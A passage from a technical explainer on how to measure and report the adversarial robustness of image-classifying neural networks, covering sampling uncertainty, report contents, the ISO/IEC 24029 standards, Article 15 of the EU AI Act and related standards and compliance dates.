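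All these figures describe the 1,000 images. If the evaluator drew them at random from a larger collection, the usual 95% margins for the two ends of the bracket are

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times0.48}{1000}}\approx 0.031,\qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{1000}}\approx 0.030$$

Sampling adds about 3 percentage points of uncertainty at each end, so robust accuracy on the whole collection probably lies between 49% and 63%. Testing 10,000 images would reduce each margin to about 1 point. It would not close the 8-point gap between the bounds, which comes from the undecided images. Only a better attack or more work by the verifier can reduce that gap.

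### The details behind the figure

The figure of 60% means little unless the reader knows how hard the evaluator tried to lower it. For the invented test above, a sufficient description might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Images | 1,000, drawn at random from the test set |
| Budget and norm | $\ell_\infty$, ε = 8/255, with brightness from 0 to 1 |
| System under attack | network with all preprocessing, 32-bit arithmetic, one image at a time |
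| Attacks | standard AutoAttack, and PGD on the margin, with library versions |
| Steps and restarts | for PGD, 500 steps of 1/255 and 20 random restarts |
| Adaptation | one attack written for the preprocessing, and two other attempts that failed |
| Checks on the attacks | found 99 of 100 planted examples; twice as many steps broke no further image |
| Verifier | name, version and settings, with 300 seconds per image |
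| Results | 300 broken, 520 proved, 80 out of time, with a record for each image |

A report should state the scale of the perturbation budget as well as its norm, because many programs rescale the pixels before the network receives them. If a program divides brightness by 0.25 and the evaluator applies a budget of 0.03 to the rescaled values, each pixel can change by only 0.0075 in brightness, or about 2/255. A reader who assumed the budget applied to the original values would take it to be about 8/255.

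A robustness claim should report library versions, because AttackBench showed that two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. It should also report the step size, since the number of steps is uninformative without it. Reporting the accuracy after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps helps too, because if accuracy is still falling at the end, the evaluator stopped too early.

The upper bound remains valid even if evaluators tune the attack's settings on the test images, because tuning can only uncover more real adversarial examples. It doesn't inflate accuracy, as tuning a classifier on those images would. An evaluator may therefore try many attacks and keep the best result for each image.

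The entry on adaptation should explain whether the attacks went through the whole defence and who designed them. Inventors who attack their own defence have a reason to stop early, so failed attacks by outsiders are more convincing. If an AI agent wrote the attack, the agent's success rate on other defences helps a reader interpret a failure. For undecided images, the report should state whether the verifier ran out of time, ran out of memory, or couldn't handle some layer of the network. A longer run may settle an image if the verifier ran out of time, but not if it couldn't handle a layer.

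Publishing the 300 adversarial examples lets anyone confirm the upper bound. The lower bound takes more trust, because most verifiers don't produce a proof that a separate program can check.

A record for each image also makes the report easy to update. If a new attack breaks 15 of the undecided images, the bracket narrows to 52–58.5%. If it breaks one of the 520 images proved robust, there is an error in the verifier, the arithmetic or the description of the test.

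### ISO/IEC 24029

The international standards on this subject are the ISO/IEC 24029 series. A technical report by ISO/IEC (2021) surveys existing methods, and the 2023 standard covers formal methods. GuardAI's *Review of EU and international standards* (2026), from a project on AI in safety-critical systems, selected both for closer study as directly applicable to assessing the robustness of neural networks.

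Under the 2023 standard, a formal analysis can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A report that follows this scheme would list the 80 undecided images separately.

A third part, on statistical methods, is still a draft. In it, ISO/IEC (2025) proposes measuring adversarial robustness by the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, and names the fast gradient method and PGD among the suitable attacks. In the example, this rate is 40% if it includes the 100 images that the network misclassified before the attack, and 33% if it covers only the other 900. The draft doesn't specify whether to include those 100 images.

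The draft also describes adversarial testing as a way to measure a drop in performance. Organisations must set a threshold before the assessment, and the system counts as robust if the drop is smaller than the threshold. If the threshold is 20 percentage points, the example network fails because its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. If the evaluator had used only the fast gradient method and measured 75% accuracy, the drop would have been 15 points and the network would have passed. A developer who wants to pass therefore benefits from a weak attack.

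Setting the threshold early doesn't prevent this, because the choice of attack remains open. The draft's two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness sets no minimum number of steps or restarts and doesn't call for adaptive attacks. A general rule in the draft does require organisations to document any tool or algorithm they use to transform test data, which seems to include the attack. An organisation that wants a meaningful test can specify the attacks and their minimum effort when it sets the threshold.

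The draft is more careful on two other points. It describes a method that resembles CLEVER but recommends using such methods only to compare models, not as an absolute assessment. When organisations assess the effect of moving a network to new hardware or software, the draft also requires them to consider changes in arithmetic and in the order of operations, which can invalidate a certificate, as the floating-point backdoors showed. ISO/IEC's catalogue lists voting on the draft as closed and the standard as still under development.

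### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for remote biometric identification or safety components of certain regulated products. *Article 15* of the Act requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under its paragraph on cybersecurity, providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples. The paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment.

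*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar division, separating adversarial from non-adversarial causes of changed outputs. The division also affects what evidence a provider needs. A test with random blur or camera vibration is relevant to the paragraph on robustness, but it provides little evidence of how a system would perform against an adversary who searches for the worst change. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a perturbation budget, a minimum robust accuracy or a choice between attacks and proofs. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

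European standards are meant to supply more detail. Once a standard becomes a harmonised standard, a provider who follows it is presumed under EU law to meet the requirements it covers. *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, is intended to support the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15. It has a clause on adversarial testing, with separate parts on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Other clauses cover acceptance criteria and test documentation. These headings match several items in the table above, including adaptation, which depends on what the attacker knows. The public enquiry on the draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body DIN (2026).

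The standard on robustness is less advanced. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a draft on accuracy and robustness, but DIN also lists a project on robustness alone, which began on 4 August 2026. The titles suggest that the committee has decided to split the subject.

### Dates for high-risk systems and the rules for aviation

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because these standards are late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* confirms that they apply to the article on robustness.

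Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

In civil aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. It must do so without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and procedures for assessing conformity. The aviation rules and the authorities that apply them, rather than the AI Act, therefore determine whether the maker of an airborne neural network has to supply a proof, an attack result or both.
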